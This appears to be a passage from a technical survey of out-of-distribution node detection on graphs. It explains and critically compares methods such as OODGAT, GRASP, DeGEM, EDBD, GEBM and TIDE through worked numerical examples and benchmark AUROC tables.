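Song and Wang (2022), in *Learning on Graphs with Out-of-Distribution Nodes*, tested the two effects separately by deleting edges from Cora. They held out some topics as OOD, trained a GCN on the rest and used the entropy of its predictions as the OOD score. Deleting all mixed edges improved detection. When they also deleted the edges among ID papers, or those among OOD papers, detection became much worse. This agrees with the model, in which mixed edges narrow the gap between ID and OOD scores and edges within a group reduce noise. In this experiment, however, the edges carried features as well as scores.

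Deleting the mixed edges had little effect on classification. Accuracy on ID nodes rose from 92.0% to 92.7% on Cora, from 81.2% to 83.2% on Amazon Computers, and by 0.2 points on Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS.

Song and Wang also prove that a graph's homophily is at least as high for the ID/OOD split as for the classes. Merging several classes into one group can give the two ends of an edge the same label, but it can't make matching labels differ. They conclude that a graph that is homophilous by class is also homophilous for OOD detection.

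The inequality is correct, but the conclusion holds only if homophily is high enough. For example, suppose a graph has four equally large classes, two ID and two OOD, with 40% of edges within a class and the other 60% between ID and OOD nodes. Random wiring would put only 25% of edges within a class, so the graph is homophilous by class. But random wiring would put 50% of edges within the ID or OOD group, compared with 40% here, so the graph is heterophilous for detection and $h$ is below the break-even point.

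### Why many updates make all scores alike

Repeated updates bring the energies of connected nodes closer together. In a chain where A links to B and B links to C, let the energies be −5, −5 and −1, with C as the OOD node:

| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 | −1 |
| 1 | −5 | −4 | −3 |
| 2 | −4.5 | −4 | −3.5 |
| 3 | −4.25 | −4 | −3.75 |

All three approach −4, the average of the starting energies weighted by each node's number of neighbours. Any connected graph behaves this way, because the updates never change the weighted average.

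C has the highest energy after every update, so AUROC would remain 100%. However, a detector that flags energies above −2 would miss C after the first update. Shrinking energy differences are therefore a problem for a fixed threshold, but they do not by themselves explain why AUROC falls after many updates.

AUROC falls when other differences between nodes outlast the ID-OOD difference. In the model, each update multiplies the ID-OOD gap by $h$, and the gap between any other two equal halves of the graph shrinks the same way, with its own value of $h$. In a citation graph, for example, 90% of a paper's neighbours might share its ID or OOD status, while 95% share its side of a split between theoretical and applied work. After eight updates, 43% of the ID-OOD gap and 66% of the theoretical-applied gap remain. After 64 updates, 0.1% and 3.8% remain, so the scores mostly separate theoretical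 papers from applied ones.

Node scores in unconnected graphs never converge to a common value. If the OOD nodes form one connected graph and the ID nodes another, the scores in each graph approach its own value, and AUROC approaches either 100% or 0%.

### OODGAT: attention that separates the groups

In practice no one can delete the mixed edges, because that would require knowing which nodes are OOD. Methods that try to limit the mixing have to estimate this instead. OODGAT, a GNN by Song and Wang, weights each neighbour by whether it seems to be the same kind of node, in-distribution or OOD.

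1. In each layer, a small classifier gives every node $i$ a score $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be OOD.
2. Each edge gets a raw weight of $e_{ij}=1-|w_i-w_j|$, which is 1 if the two scores agree and 0 if they are opposite.
3. A softmax over the node's neighbours and the node itself turns the raw weights into shares, and the layer averages features with these shares.

The aim is to block messages between ID and OOD nodes, but the softmax only weakens them. Even with perfect scores, a neighbour of the other kind has an unnormalised weight of $e^0=1$, compared with $e^1\approx2.72$ for one of the same kind. For a node with a self-loop and five neighbours of each kind, the other kind's share of the total weight falls only from 45% to 23%.

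The training nodes have no OOD labels, so the small classifier must learn from the model's uncertainty. A consistency loss makes $w$ agree with the entropy of the final predictions. An entropy loss makes the predictions more uniform for nodes whose $w$ is above a threshold. A discrepancy loss brings the two layers' values of $w$ closer together.

The consistency loss matters most. On Amazon Computers, AUROC was 56.9% without any of the three losses, 90.0% with the consistency loss alone and 93.1% with all three. Adding only the entropy loss reduced AUROC to 53.5%, since that loss relies on $w$ being roughly right.

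These losses can also reinforce a mistake. If the classifier assigns a high $w$ to a group of ID nodes, the entropy loss makes their predictions more uniform. The higher entropy then seems to confirm the high $w$, and the attention weights increasingly cut these nodes off from the ID neighbours that could correct the mistake.

In the original experiments on left-out classes, OODGAT achieved a higher AUROC than the better of two standard attention networks, with 93.6% against 90.4% on Cora and 91.9% against 81.1% on LastFM Asia, a social network of music listeners. All of these models were helped by a validation set with as many OOD nodes as ID nodes, which a real user would not have.

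### GRASP: added edges among training nodes

GRASP, from *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2024), keeps the mixed edges but adds others to counteract them. It needs no retraining and can propagate various scores. By default it uses the top softmax probability, so a higher score here means a node is more likely to be ID.

Their first theorem says when ordinary propagation preserves the gap. Take $N_s$ test nodes of each kind, and let an edge exist with probability $p_{\text{same}}$ between two nodes of the same kind and $p_{\text{mixed}}$ between two of different kinds. If the gap is positive at first and

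$$p_{\text{same}}-p_{\text{mixed}}>\frac{1}{N_s},$$

one round of propagation is unlikely to shrink it by more than a small tolerance. Put differently, each node should have, on average, at least one more neighbour of its own kind than of the other kind.

Averaging the neighbours' scores always shrinks the gap if any edges are mixed, but the theorem sums the scores, which enlarges both the gap and the noise. If six of a node's ten neighbours are of its own kind, the sum doubles the gap but multiplies the noise by 3.16. The separation falls from 2 to 1.26, so the theorem's condition does not guarantee better detection.

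The second theorem justifies adding edges. Let $G$ be a set of training nodes, all of them ID, and let $E$ be a matrix with a 1 for every pair of nodes in $G$. If $G$ has more edges to ID test nodes than to the same number of OOD test nodes, then adding $\delta E$ to the adjacency matrix, for any $\delta>0$, widens the gap after two rounds. The proof starts by expanding the square:

$$(A+\delta E)^2=A^2+\delta(AE+EA)+\delta^2E^2.$$

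Test nodes are not in $G$, so their rows of $E$ are zero and only $\delta AE$ changes their scores. This term increases each test node's score by the product of $\delta$, the node's number of edges to $G$, and the total score of $G$. If scores are non-negative, nodes with more edges to $G$ get a larger increase, and by assumption these are mostly ID nodes.

To choose $G$, GRASP has to guess which test nodes are ID:

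1. It treats the test nodes with the most confident predictions as probably ID and those with the least confident as probably OOD, and ignores the rest.
2. For each training node, it divides the number of edges to probable ID nodes by one plus the number of edges to probable OOD nodes. A paper with six of the former and one of the latter scores 3, and a paper with three of each scores 0.75.
3. It takes the half of the training nodes with the highest ratios and links them all to each other.
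4. It propagates the scores eight times over the enlarged graph.

The table gives AUROC in percent on left-out classes. Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilous graphs of linked Wikipedia pages.

| Graph | No propagation | Ordinary propagation | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.56 | 88.02 | 93.50 |
| Amazon Photo | 89.34 | 95.32 | 96.68 |
| Coauthor CS | 94.34 | 97.15 | 97.75 |
| Chameleon | 57.96 | 50.35 | 76.93 |
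| Squirrel | 48.51 | 36.21 | 61.09 |

Much of the improvement comes from linking training nodes, even when they are chosen at random. Averaged over the five graphs, ordinary propagation reaches 73.4%, linking a random half of the training nodes reaches 81.2%, and GRASP's selection reaches 85.2%. The selection matters most on Chameleon, where linking a random half gives 65.3% and linking the half with the lowest ratios gives 54.6%.

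GRASP uses its guesses about test nodes only to choose among training nodes, which are certain to be ID. Ma, Sun and colleagues also tried adding edges directly among the probable ID nodes and among the probable OOD nodes. The average AUROC fell to 65.9%, and on Cora it was 59.2%, far below the 84.6% without propagation. Each wrong guess in that version creates new mixed edges, which spread the error to more nodes. In GRASP, a wrong guess can only make the choice of training nodes less useful.

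Even with the added edges, GRASP can miss most of the OOD nodes that are hardest to detect, those with mixed edges. On arxiv-year, a heterophilous citation graph, the original scores detect 8.3% of these nodes. Ordinary propagation reduces this to 4.3%, and GRASP raises it only to 16.2%, although the overall AUROC rises from 47.2% to 81.2%.

The same experiments cast doubt on an earlier sign that propagation can help when plain energy does worse than guessing. On Reddit2, Tolloso and Bacciu report an AUROC of 61.99% for GNNSafe, but Ma, Sun and colleagues report 31.99%, below their 44.13% for plain energy. The two GNNSafe figures differ by only one digit, and both papers report exactly 27.35% for GNNSafe on Patents, so the difference on Reddit2 may be a copying error.

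### DeGEM: energy that does not rely on homophily

*Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoids propagating scores. Its method, DeGEM, gets its information about the graph from the node representations and then trains a separate network to compute energy from them.

The encoder runs up to five rounds of feature averaging, processes the result of each round separately, and then joins these results with the node's original features. It can therefore learn that ordinary nodes of one class tend to have neighbours of another class, whereas a single average would mix the two classes' features. The encoder learns from the ID labels and from a contrastive task, in which it compares each node with a summary of the whole graph to tell real nodes from nodes with shuffled features.

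**Energy.** A small network $f$ gives each representation $z$ an energy. Its training loss is

$$L=\frac1N\sum_i f(z_i)-\frac1M\sum_j f(\tilde z_j),$$

where the $z_i$ are representations of real training nodes and the $\tilde z_j$ are artificial ones. DeGEM produces the artificial ones by starting from given points and taking 20 small, noisy steps towards lower energy. Minimising the loss lowers the energy of real nodes and raises it wherever the artificial points end up. Ordinary classifier training has no such second term.

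The energy also depends on the summary of the graph, in which nodes with low energy have more weight. This weighting helps if low energy identifies typical nodes. If $f$ wrongly gives unusual nodes low energy, they have too much influence on the energies of other nodes. The weighting lowered average AUROC from 95.6% to 94.6% when $f$ did not use the summary, but it helped slightly when $f$ did.

DeGEM has to estimate the distribution of ID representations, which is harder than predicting a label but doesn't require a guess about each test node. It also works with few labels, averaging 96.7% AUROC over four graphs with a tenth of the training labels and 96.9% with all of them.

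On three heterophilous graphs, the average AUROC was 70.01% for energy, 55.23% for GNNSafe and 97.55% for DeGEM. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop from energy to GNNSafe to heterophily, but mixed edges can explain only part of it. The table shows the drop in percentage points for each kind of test.

| Graph | Altered structure | Interpolated features | Left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 57.6 | 10.3 | 7.7 |
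| Actor | 32.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Cornell | 8.4 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

About three quarters of the total drop comes from the altered-structure tests. If these follow the design of Wu and colleagues, as the paper indicates, the OOD nodes are in a separate graph and there are no mixed edges. The drop is only 1.5 to 7.7 points in the tests with left-out classes, where mixed edges do exist. One possible cause of the altered-structure drop is that nodes with few neighbours take on the energy of highly connected ones, which would raise ID scores if the best-connected ID nodes have high energy. Tuning the two methods separately may also contribute.

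DeGEM's gains on left-out classes are large, but some are more convincing than others. It reached an AUROC of 89.68% on Chameleon and 90.90% on Cornell. On Actor it reached 100.00%, against 55.00% for energy, while classifying only 36% of the ID nodes correctly. Perfect detection of unseen classes is surprising when the known ones are so hard to tell apart, and an unintended difference between the ID and OOD nodes in the test could explain it.

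The gain also depends on combining the new energy with the contrastive task. On two homophilous and two heterophilous graphs, classifier energy had an average AUROC of 76.9%. Training $f$ without the contrastive task lowered this to 72.2%, and using the contrastive task with classifier energy lowered it to 73.9%. Combining $f$ with the contrastive task raised it to 87.8%, and adding the multi-round encoder raised it further to 95.6%.

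### EDBD: more weight for similar energies

*Spreading Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Um et al., 2025) keeps propagation but reduces it wherever neighbours' energies differ. Its method, EDBD, is designed for OOD nodes that spread through a graph, such as people who catch a new virus.

The benchmark starts with a few random OOD nodes. At each time step, an OOD node infects each ID neighbour with probability $\gamma$, so a node with $m$ infected neighbours becomes OOD with probability $1-(1-\gamma)^m$. With $\gamma=0.3$ and three infected neighbours, this probability is 66%. An infected node gets new features from an OOD source, and in one version of the test it can recover. The simulation continues until more than 75% of nodes are OOD, and the detector's score is its average AUROC over all time steps. Early on, most neighbours of an infected node are ID, so edges between ID and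 OOD nodes are unavoidable.

EDBD computes two quantities from the initial energies. The weight of a neighbour $j$ for node $i$ is

$$s_{ij}\propto\frac{1}{\epsilon R+(1-\epsilon)\,|E_i-E_j|},$$

where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest energy in the graph and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The weights of a node's neighbours sum to 1. EDBD also measures how much the energies of a node and its neighbours vary. The more they vary, the less the node's energy moves towards the weighted average.

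For example, take $R=6$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and an OOD node with an energy of −2, one OOD neighbour at −2.5 and two ID neighbours at −6. The neighbours' weights are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, which give an average of −3.67 instead of the ordinary −4.83. If the variation also moves the node's energy only 25% of the way to this average, instead of the usual 50%, its new energy is −2.42. GNNSafe would give −3.42, so the node would be wrongly classified as ID at a threshold of −3.

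The same rule also preserves errors. Suppose an OOD node has a misleading energy of −6, two OOD neighbours at −2 and −2.5, and one ID neighbour at −6. An ordinary update would raise its energy to −4.75. EDBD gives 77% of the weight to the ID neighbour and applies the same reduced movement, so the energy rises only to −5.78. EDBD therefore avoids mixing but loses some of the correction that makes propagation useful. Um and colleagues limit the method to graphs where connected nodes tend to have similar values.

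The table gives average AUROC in percent for the version without recovery. The COVID-19 test uses the LastFM Asia network with simulated symptoms and starts from several infected people. Its ID classes are healthy people and those with allergies, colds or flu.

| Test | Energy | GNNSafe | EDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 96.36 | 93.45 | 97.54 |
| LastFM Asia | 93.56 | 83.73 | 94.10 |
| COVID-19 | 82.66 | 82.21 | 83.29 |

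GNNSafe makes detection worse in all three tests. EDBD mostly avoids this damage but improves on plain energy by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. On Cora, the similarity weights alone raised AUROC from GNNSafe's 93.45% to 97.51%, so the reduced movement added almost nothing.

The improvement over GNNSafe is smaller on left-out classes, where the OOD nodes already form clusters. AUROC rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points on Cora, Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS, and by 2.7 points on Amazon Computers.

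### OODGAT in other experiments

The papers on GRASP, DeGEM and EDBD all reran OODGAT, and their results show how unreliable a detector that learns from its own uncertainty can be. These are the AUROCs on left-out classes, in percent:

| Experiment | Cora | Amazon Photo | Coauthor CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Wang | 93.6 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| Ma, Sun and colleagues | 53.63 | 66.95 | 52.18 |
| Chen and colleagues | 95.57 | 99.18 | not tested |
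| Um and colleagues | 64.81 | 97.27 | 96.83 |

The studies may differ in which classes they leave out and how carefully they tuned OODGAT, but Chen and colleagues found a similar collapse within one set of experiments. On Cora, OODGAT's AUROC fell from 95.57% with left-out classes to 53.75% with altered structure and 57.03% with interpolated features. In the last two tests, its accuracy on ID papers was only 34.9% and 14.5%, compared with about 79% for the GCN behind the energy baseline. This would happen if OODGAT mistook many ID papers for OOD and the entropy loss made their predictions nearly uniform.

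## Combining uncertainty from the node, its neighbourhood and its cluster

GPN has one score that detects strange features and another that detects unfamiliar clusters, so users must guess which kind of OOD node to expect. In 2024, Fuchsgruber and colleagues proposed a graph energy-based model (GEBM) that combines scores at several scales into one. It is post-hoc, and fitting it to a trained GNN took less than a second in their experiments.

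### Three energies from one classifier

GEBM first runs the trained classifier with no edges except self-loops. The logits $f_y(v)$ then depend only on the features of node $v$, so neighbours can't dilute an anomaly before GEBM measures it. The edges return in a second step, through an operator $P$ that repeats GNNSafe's averaging update. This gives three energies:

$$E_{\text{ind}}(v)=-\log\sum_y e^{f_y(v)},\qquad E_{\text{loc}}(v)=-\log\sum_y e^{(Pf_y)(v)},\qquad E_{\text{grp}}(v)=(P E_{\text{ind}})(v).$$

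Independent energy ignores the graph. Local energy averages each class's logits over the neighbourhood and then sums over classes. Group energy sums over classes first and then averages, as GNNSafe does.

The order of averaging and computing the energy matters when neighbours disagree. Suppose two neighbours have logits (4, 0) and (0, 4), and $P$ averages them equally. Each has an energy of $-\log(e^4+1)=-4.02$, so the group energy is also −4.02, the same as if they had agreed. Averaging the logits first gives (2, 2), and the disagreement raises the local energy to $-\log(2e^2)=-2.69$.

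GEBM combines the three with a soft maximum:

$$E_{\text{GEBM}}=\log\left(e^{E_{\text{ind}}}+e^{E_{\text{loc}}}+e^{E_{\text{grp}}}\right).$$

The result exceeds the largest of the three by at most $\log 3\approx1.10$, so a single high energy is enough to raise the score. The table shows four nodes with two neighbours each. $P$ gives half the weight to the node itself and a quarter to each neighbour.

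| Node's logits | Both neighbours' logits | Independent | Local | Group | Soft maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), ordinary | (4, 0) | −4.02 | −4.02 | −4.02 | −2.92 | −12.05 |
| (0, 0), weak support | (4, 0) | −0.69 | −2.13 | −2.36 | −0.34 | −5.18 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 4), conflicting | −4.02 | −2.69 | −4.02 | −2.27 | −10.73 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 0), weak support | −4.02 | −2.13 | −2.36 | −1.46 | −8.50 |

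Local energy is at least as high as group energy in every row. This is always true when $P$ takes weighted averages, because the log of a sum of exponentials is convex. Including group energy would therefore never change an ordinary maximum, and it can add at most $\log 2\approx0.69$ to the soft maximum. In their experiments, Fuchsgruber and colleagues add the three energies instead, which gives group energy full weight. The sum ranks these four nodes in the same order as the soft maximum.

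### Keeping energy high far from the training data

As shown earlier, energy computed from logits can fall without limit as an input becomes more extreme. Running the classifier without edges makes this worse, since no ordinary neighbours moderate the extreme values. GEBM therefore corrects the energy of each class before computing any of the three scores:

$$\hat E(z,y)=-f_y(z)-\gamma\log\mathcal N(z\mid\mu_y,\Sigma_y).$$

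Here $z$ is the node's latent representation, and $\mathcal N$ is a Gaussian density fitted to the training nodes of class $y$. The corrected $-\hat E(z,y)$ replaces the logit in the formulas above.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, two classes have logits $z$ and $-z$, and training nodes lie near 1 and −1. Uncorrected energy falls from −1.13 at $z=1$ to −10 at $z=10$. With Gaussians of standard deviation 1 centred at 1 and −1, and $\gamma=1$, corrected energy rises from −0.10 to 31.4 over the same range.

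Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove that the corrected energy corresponds to a proper density over representations. For each class $y$, completing the square shows that $e^{-\hat E(z,y)}$ is a positive multiple of a Gaussian with mean $\mu_y+\Sigma_y w_y/\gamma$ and covariance $\Sigma_y/\gamma$, where $w_y$ is the class's weight vector in the last layer. The sum over the finitely many classes therefore has a finite integral and goes to zero as $z$ moves infinitely far in any direction.

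The correction always works for inputs that are far enough away, but how far depends on $\gamma$. In the example, the formula for the mean implies that the first class's energy is lowest at $z=2$ instead of at the class centre, $z=1$. With $\gamma=0.1$ it would be lowest at $z=11$, and the distant input at 10 would again look more familiar than a typical training node. Fuchsgruber and colleagues choose $\gamma$ so that the logits and the Gaussian part have similar ranges on the training nodes.

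The guarantee applies to representations, not to the original features. The conference abstract by Fuchsgruber and colleagues placed the density "in the data space", but the current version of the paper restricts it to the latent space. A CoraML paper has 2,879 features and the hidden layer has 64 units, so without edges, at least 2,815 independent directions of change in the features leave the hidden layer unchanged. No score computed from that layer can detect changes in those directions. Random noise is easier to detect because it almost never lies entirely in them.

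### What each energy contributes

An ablation measures the effect of each part on AUROC, given in percent. As before, the test with Gaussian features alters half of the nodes.

| Score | Left-out classes | Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary energy, with edges | 87.5 | 24.7 |
| Independent energy | 79.2 | 99.7 |
| Local energy | 86.9 | 62.1 |
| Group energy | 91.7 | 62.8 |
| GEBM without the Gaussian term | 90.1 | 1.4 |
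| GEBM | 89.7 | 89.8 |

Without the Gaussian term, GEBM ranks nearly every noisy node as more in-distribution than nearly every ordinary one. Adding the term raises AUROC on noisy nodes from 1.4% to 89.8% and lowers it by only 0.4 points on left-out classes.

GEBM, the combined score, is not the best in either column. Group energy scores 2.0 points higher on left-out classes, and independent energy scores 9.9 points higher on Gaussian features. A user who knew which shift to expect would do better with one of those, but independent energy scores 10.5 points below GEBM on left-out classes, and group energy scores 27.0 points below it on Gaussian features.

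Local and group energy do badly on noise because the correction creates very high energies, which spread to neighbouring nodes. In the one-dimensional example, suppose an ordinary node at $z=1$ has one ordinary neighbour and one at $z=10$. With the weights used above, its group energy is 7.8 instead of −0.10, so it looks anomalous too. When half the nodes are noisy, most ordinary nodes have a noisy neighbour.

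Averaging evidence instead of energy avoids this contamination. GEBM can treat $e^{-\hat E(z,y)}$ as evidence for class $y$, pass it along the edges and add it to a prior, as GPN does with its counts. The node at $z=10$ then contributes only about $10^{-14}$, so its ordinary neighbours determine the prediction. In the experiments of Fuchsgruber and colleagues, this kept accuracy about as high as GPN's as the share of noisy nodes grew. A user who wants only the uncertainty score can keep the original classifier's predictions.

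### Results on features and left-out classes

The main experiments are inductive, and each result is an average over five data splits with five random initialisations each. HEAT, a baseline from image classification, trains several corrected energy models and combines them into one score. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Dataset and test | Energy | GNNSafe | GPN | HEAT | GEBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
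| CoraML, left-out classes | 89.9 | 91.6 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 91.6 |
| CoraML, coin-toss features | 58.6 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 64.4 | 94.5 |
| CoraML, Gaussian features | 25.7 | 35.3 | 55.5 | 76.0 | 86.4 |
| Amazon Photo, left-out classes | 75.2 | 75.6 | 87.3 | 77.3 | 83.6 |
| Amazon Photo, coin-toss features | 52.1 | 50.9 | 54.9 | 51.8 | 64.2 |
| Amazon Photo, Gaussian features | 42.6 | 46.4 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 92.4 |
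| Coauthor CS, left-out classes | 89.9 | 92.1 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 92.8 |
| Coauthor CS, coin-toss features | 71.6 | 63.0 | 59.7 | 70.0 | 99.5 |
| Coauthor CS, Gaussian features | 28.8 | 36.9 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 90.0 |

GEBM's large gains are on noisy features. On left-out classes, it ties with GNNSafe on CoraML, leads it by 0.7 points on Coauthor CS and trails GPN by 3.7 points on Amazon Photo. Even the plain entropy of the GCN's predictions reaches 89.7% on both CoraML and Coauthor CS.

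The comparison uses only one epistemic score per method, so GPN's results come from its score with neighbours. Its score without neighbours would probably do much better on noise, as it did in Stadler and colleagues' experiments.

GEBM's weakest result in the table is 64.2%, for coin-toss features on Amazon Photo, where the coin toss changes nodes less than in CoraML.

The advantage also depends on the GNN. GEBM's AUROC on Gaussian features was 86.6% with a GCN and 76.5% with GAT, but only 53.6% with GIN and 54.7% with GraphSAGE. With GAT, it was worse than ordinary energy on left-out classes (85.0% against 90.2%). Part of the reason may be that GEBM runs the classifier without edges, which never happens in training, and this may affect some architectures more than others.

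A more serious failure occurred when Fuchsgruber and colleagues limited how much a GCN's weights could stretch its inputs. At the tightest limit, GEBM detected Gaussian features almost perfectly (99.6%), but its AUROC on left-out classes was 14.1%, against 60.3% for ordinary energy. At the loosest limit, its AUROC on left-out classes rose to 89.4%. The Gaussian term is useful only if the network places unfamiliar classes away from familiar ones, and a tightly limited network may place them closer to the class centres than many ID nodes are. The density can therefore rank nodes in the wrong order, even though it is always mathematically valid.

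In the transductive setting, GPN and S-BGCN had better average ranks than GEBM on two datasets. Fuchsgruber and colleagues suggest this is because OOD nodes were present during training, so evidential models could learn to assign them little evidence.

### TIDE: separating features from structure during training

GEBM leaves the classifier unchanged, but in 2026 Wang and colleagues introduced TIDE (tri-component information decomposition), which changes how the classifier learns. They argue that ordinary training also teaches a classifier to use cues that happen to work only in the training data, such as a biomarker that predicts a disease in one hospital but not in another. A classifier that relies only on a node's features, or only on its edges, may then remain confident when the other changes.

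TIDE divides information about the label into three parts. Let $X$ be the features, $A$ the edges, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the representation the classifier uses. Mutual information, $I(U;V)$, measures how much one variable reveals about another, and a bar means "given what is already known". The decomposition is

$$I(X,A;Y)=\underbrace{I(Z;Y)}_{\text{joint}}+\underbrace{I(X;Y\mid Z)}_{\text{features only}}+\underbrace{I(A;Y\mid Z)}_{\text{structure only}}.$$

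Wang and colleagues derive this equation by requiring $X$ and $A$ to be independent given $Z$, but that condition is not enough. Suppose $X$ and $A$ are independent fair coin tosses, $Y$ indicates whether they match, and $Z$ is constant. The left side is one bit, because the two tosses together determine the label. All three terms on the right are zero, because neither toss alone gives any information about the label. The equation is reliable only when $Z$ already contains such interactions, so it describes the goal of training better than it describes any given network.

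In practice, TIDE trains three networks:

- The joint network is a GCN that uses features and edges and produces $Z$.
- The feature network uses each node's own features and no edges.
- The structure network is a GCN in which every node has the same constant feature, so it can learn only from the edges.

Each network learns to predict the label under the information bottleneck described earlier. A second penalty discourages any two networks from encoding the same information. The third part of the loss is meant to make $X$ and $A$ independent given $Z$, and TIDE implements it by training a small network to reconstruct the features from $Z$.

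After training, TIDE discards the feature and structure networks. It computes energy from the joint network alone and propagates it exactly as GNNSafe does. Detection therefore takes about as long as with GNNSafe, although training takes more computation.

$Z$ is meant to keep what features and edges reveal together and to discard cues that come from only one of them. That can't be literally what happens in a citation graph, where a paper's words often identify its topic without any citations. That cue is legitimate, and $Z$ presumably keeps most of it, since accuracy on Cora with weak penalties is 82.56%, slightly above GNNSafe's 81.56%. Stronger separation is harmful. In the Cora test with interpolated features, raising the weight of the penalty on overlap between networks from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered AUROC from 97.88% to 78.49%. At a weight of 1, AUROC was 47.82% and only 24.37% of ID papers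 were classified correctly.

### Where TIDE's gains come from

Adding the parts of TIDE one at a time gives these AUROCs, in percent. All of the versions propagate energy.

| Training | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Twitch | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (GNNSafe) | 91.20 | 84.89 | 93.82 | 66.33 | 70.58 |
| Information bottleneck | 95.18 | 91.50 | 96.58 | 73.50 | 72.15 |
| Plus independence term | 95.23 | 91.99 | 96.94 | 87.61 | 72.68 |
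| Full TIDE | 95.58 | 92.27 | 97.35 | 89.72 | 72.72 |

The bottleneck alone accounts for 73% to 91% of the total gain on the four citation graphs, where the parts that separate features from structure add less than one point. Those parts add 16 points on Twitch. Wang and colleagues suggest that features and structure are more closely related in Twitch than in the artificial tests.

They also offer a proof that the bottleneck makes predictions more confident on ID nodes and less confident on OOD nodes. The first half relies on a lemma that representations with less variation within a class give sharper predictions. A network that gives every node the same representation has no variation but can't predict anything, so the lemma holds only if the network also stays accurate. The second half assumes that a network will represent OOD nodes diffusely because it never learned to compress them. But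 an ordinary classifier can be almost certain about extreme inputs, and the bottleneck doesn't prevent this. Because of these gaps, the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

The gains also depend on the kind of OOD node. The table gives AUROC in percent for the separate tests.

| Test | GNNSafe | NODESafe | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, altered structure | 87.64 | 92.27 | 95.15 |
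| Cora, interpolated features | 92.76 | 96.11 | 97.88 |
| Cora, left-out classes | 93.19 | 91.68 | 93.70 |
| Citeseer, altered structure | 79.87 | 87.70 | 91.89 |
| Citeseer, interpolated features | 84.07 | 85.11 | 93.96 |
| Citeseer, left-out classes | 90.73 | 90.59 | 90.97 |
| Amazon Photo, altered structure | 98.60 | 98.54 | 98.97 |
| Amazon Photo, interpolated features | 98.46 | 98.42 | 98.65 |
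| Amazon Photo, left-out classes | 96.92 | 96.56 | 96.86 |

TIDE improves on GNNSafe by 5 to 12 points in the first two tests on Cora and Citeseer, but by at most half a point on left-out classes. Wang and colleagues list 2,708 papers each for the ID and OOD graphs in the altered-feature test on Cora, which supports the earlier inference about that test. The large gains therefore come from tests in which ID and OOD nodes don't share edges.

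On Twitch, TIDE's 23-point lead over NODESafe may not be real. Wang and colleagues got an average AUROC of 66.48% when they reran NODESafe. NODESafe's original 2024 results average 89.99% over the same three regions, slightly above TIDE's 89.72%. Wang and colleagues note that software, data and missing hyperparameters may explain differences between their reruns and the original results.

### TIDE against DeGEM and GOLD

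Two detectors from 2025 are stronger competitors. DeGEM trains a separate network to compute energy, as described earlier. GOLD, by an overlapping group of researchers, generates artificial OOD representations and trains the classifier to separate them from real ones. Wang and colleagues ran both, and they also tried adding TIDE's training objective to each. These are the AUROCs as printed, in percent:

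| Test | TIDE | DeGEM | DeGEM with TIDE | GOLD | GOLD with TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, left-out classes | 93.70 | 92.24 | 95.85 | 95.36 | 94.85 |
| PubMed, altered structure | 97.25 | 95.37 | 97.20 | 88.01 | 91.13 |
| PubMed, interpolated features | 97.44 | 99.63 | 99.67 | 87.28 | 93.15 |
| Amazon Photo, interpolated features | 98.65 | 97.34 | 97.71 | 99.52 | 99.61 |
| Citeseer, altered structure | 91.89 | 94.93 | 96.92 | 78.09 | 78.61 |

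TIDE beats DeGEM in three of the five tests. Adding TIDE's objective to DeGEM raises AUROC in all five, so the two methods seem to complement each other.

Some of the figures for GOLD can't be right. On PubMed with interpolated features, its FPR95 is 6.98%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID nodes rejects 93.02% of OOD nodes. Its AUROC must then be at least $0.95\times0.9302$, or 88.4%, but the printed figure is 87.28%. The AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, printed as 98.49%, were probably swapped. If they were also swapped in the other PubMed test and on Citeseer, GOLD's AUROCs in those tests are 97.84% and 82.12%, and it beats TIDE in every test except the one on Citeseer. Adding TIDE's objective to GOLD helped in four of the five tests, whichever column is the AUROC.

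### Opposite views of feature-only information

GEBM includes a score based on a node's own features, on the premise that an anomaly may be visible only there. TIDE, by contrast, uses only the joint network for detection, on the premise that feature-only information can cause false confidence.

A cue can be unreliable for predicting a label and still be useful for detecting novelty, so the two premises conflict less than they seem to. For example, if a hospital's biomarker readings suddenly fall outside their usual range, a detector should report the change even though a classifier should perhaps stop relying on those readings. TIDE's feature network could in principle supply such a signal, but TIDE discards it before detection.

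This choice would matter most for a single node with unusual features among ordinary neighbours. TIDE's joint network averages features over neighbours before it computes energy, and then averages the energy, so it can dilute the anomaly twice. TIDE's tests don't cover this case because they change the features of every node in a separate graph. The comparison by Wang and colleagues also omits GEBM. GEBM works with any GNN that outputs logits, so a user could also apply it to a classifier trained with TIDE's objective. This would restore a feature-only score while keeping the bottleneck.

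## Which measures hold up when the graph structure shifts

Under a structural shift, OOD nodes can have familiar features and classes, so a detector must rely mostly on how they connect to other nodes. Wu and colleagues' altered-structure test is a crude version of this problem because it puts the OOD nodes in a separate graph with random edges. Other tests keep the real graph and choose the OOD nodes by their position in it.

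### Splitting a graph by position

Bazhenov and colleagues compute one structural property for every node, sort the nodes by it, and treat one half as ID and the other half as OOD. This works on any graph. They use three properties, two of which come from PageRank:

$$\pi=(1-\alpha)\,AD^{-1}\pi+\alpha p.$$

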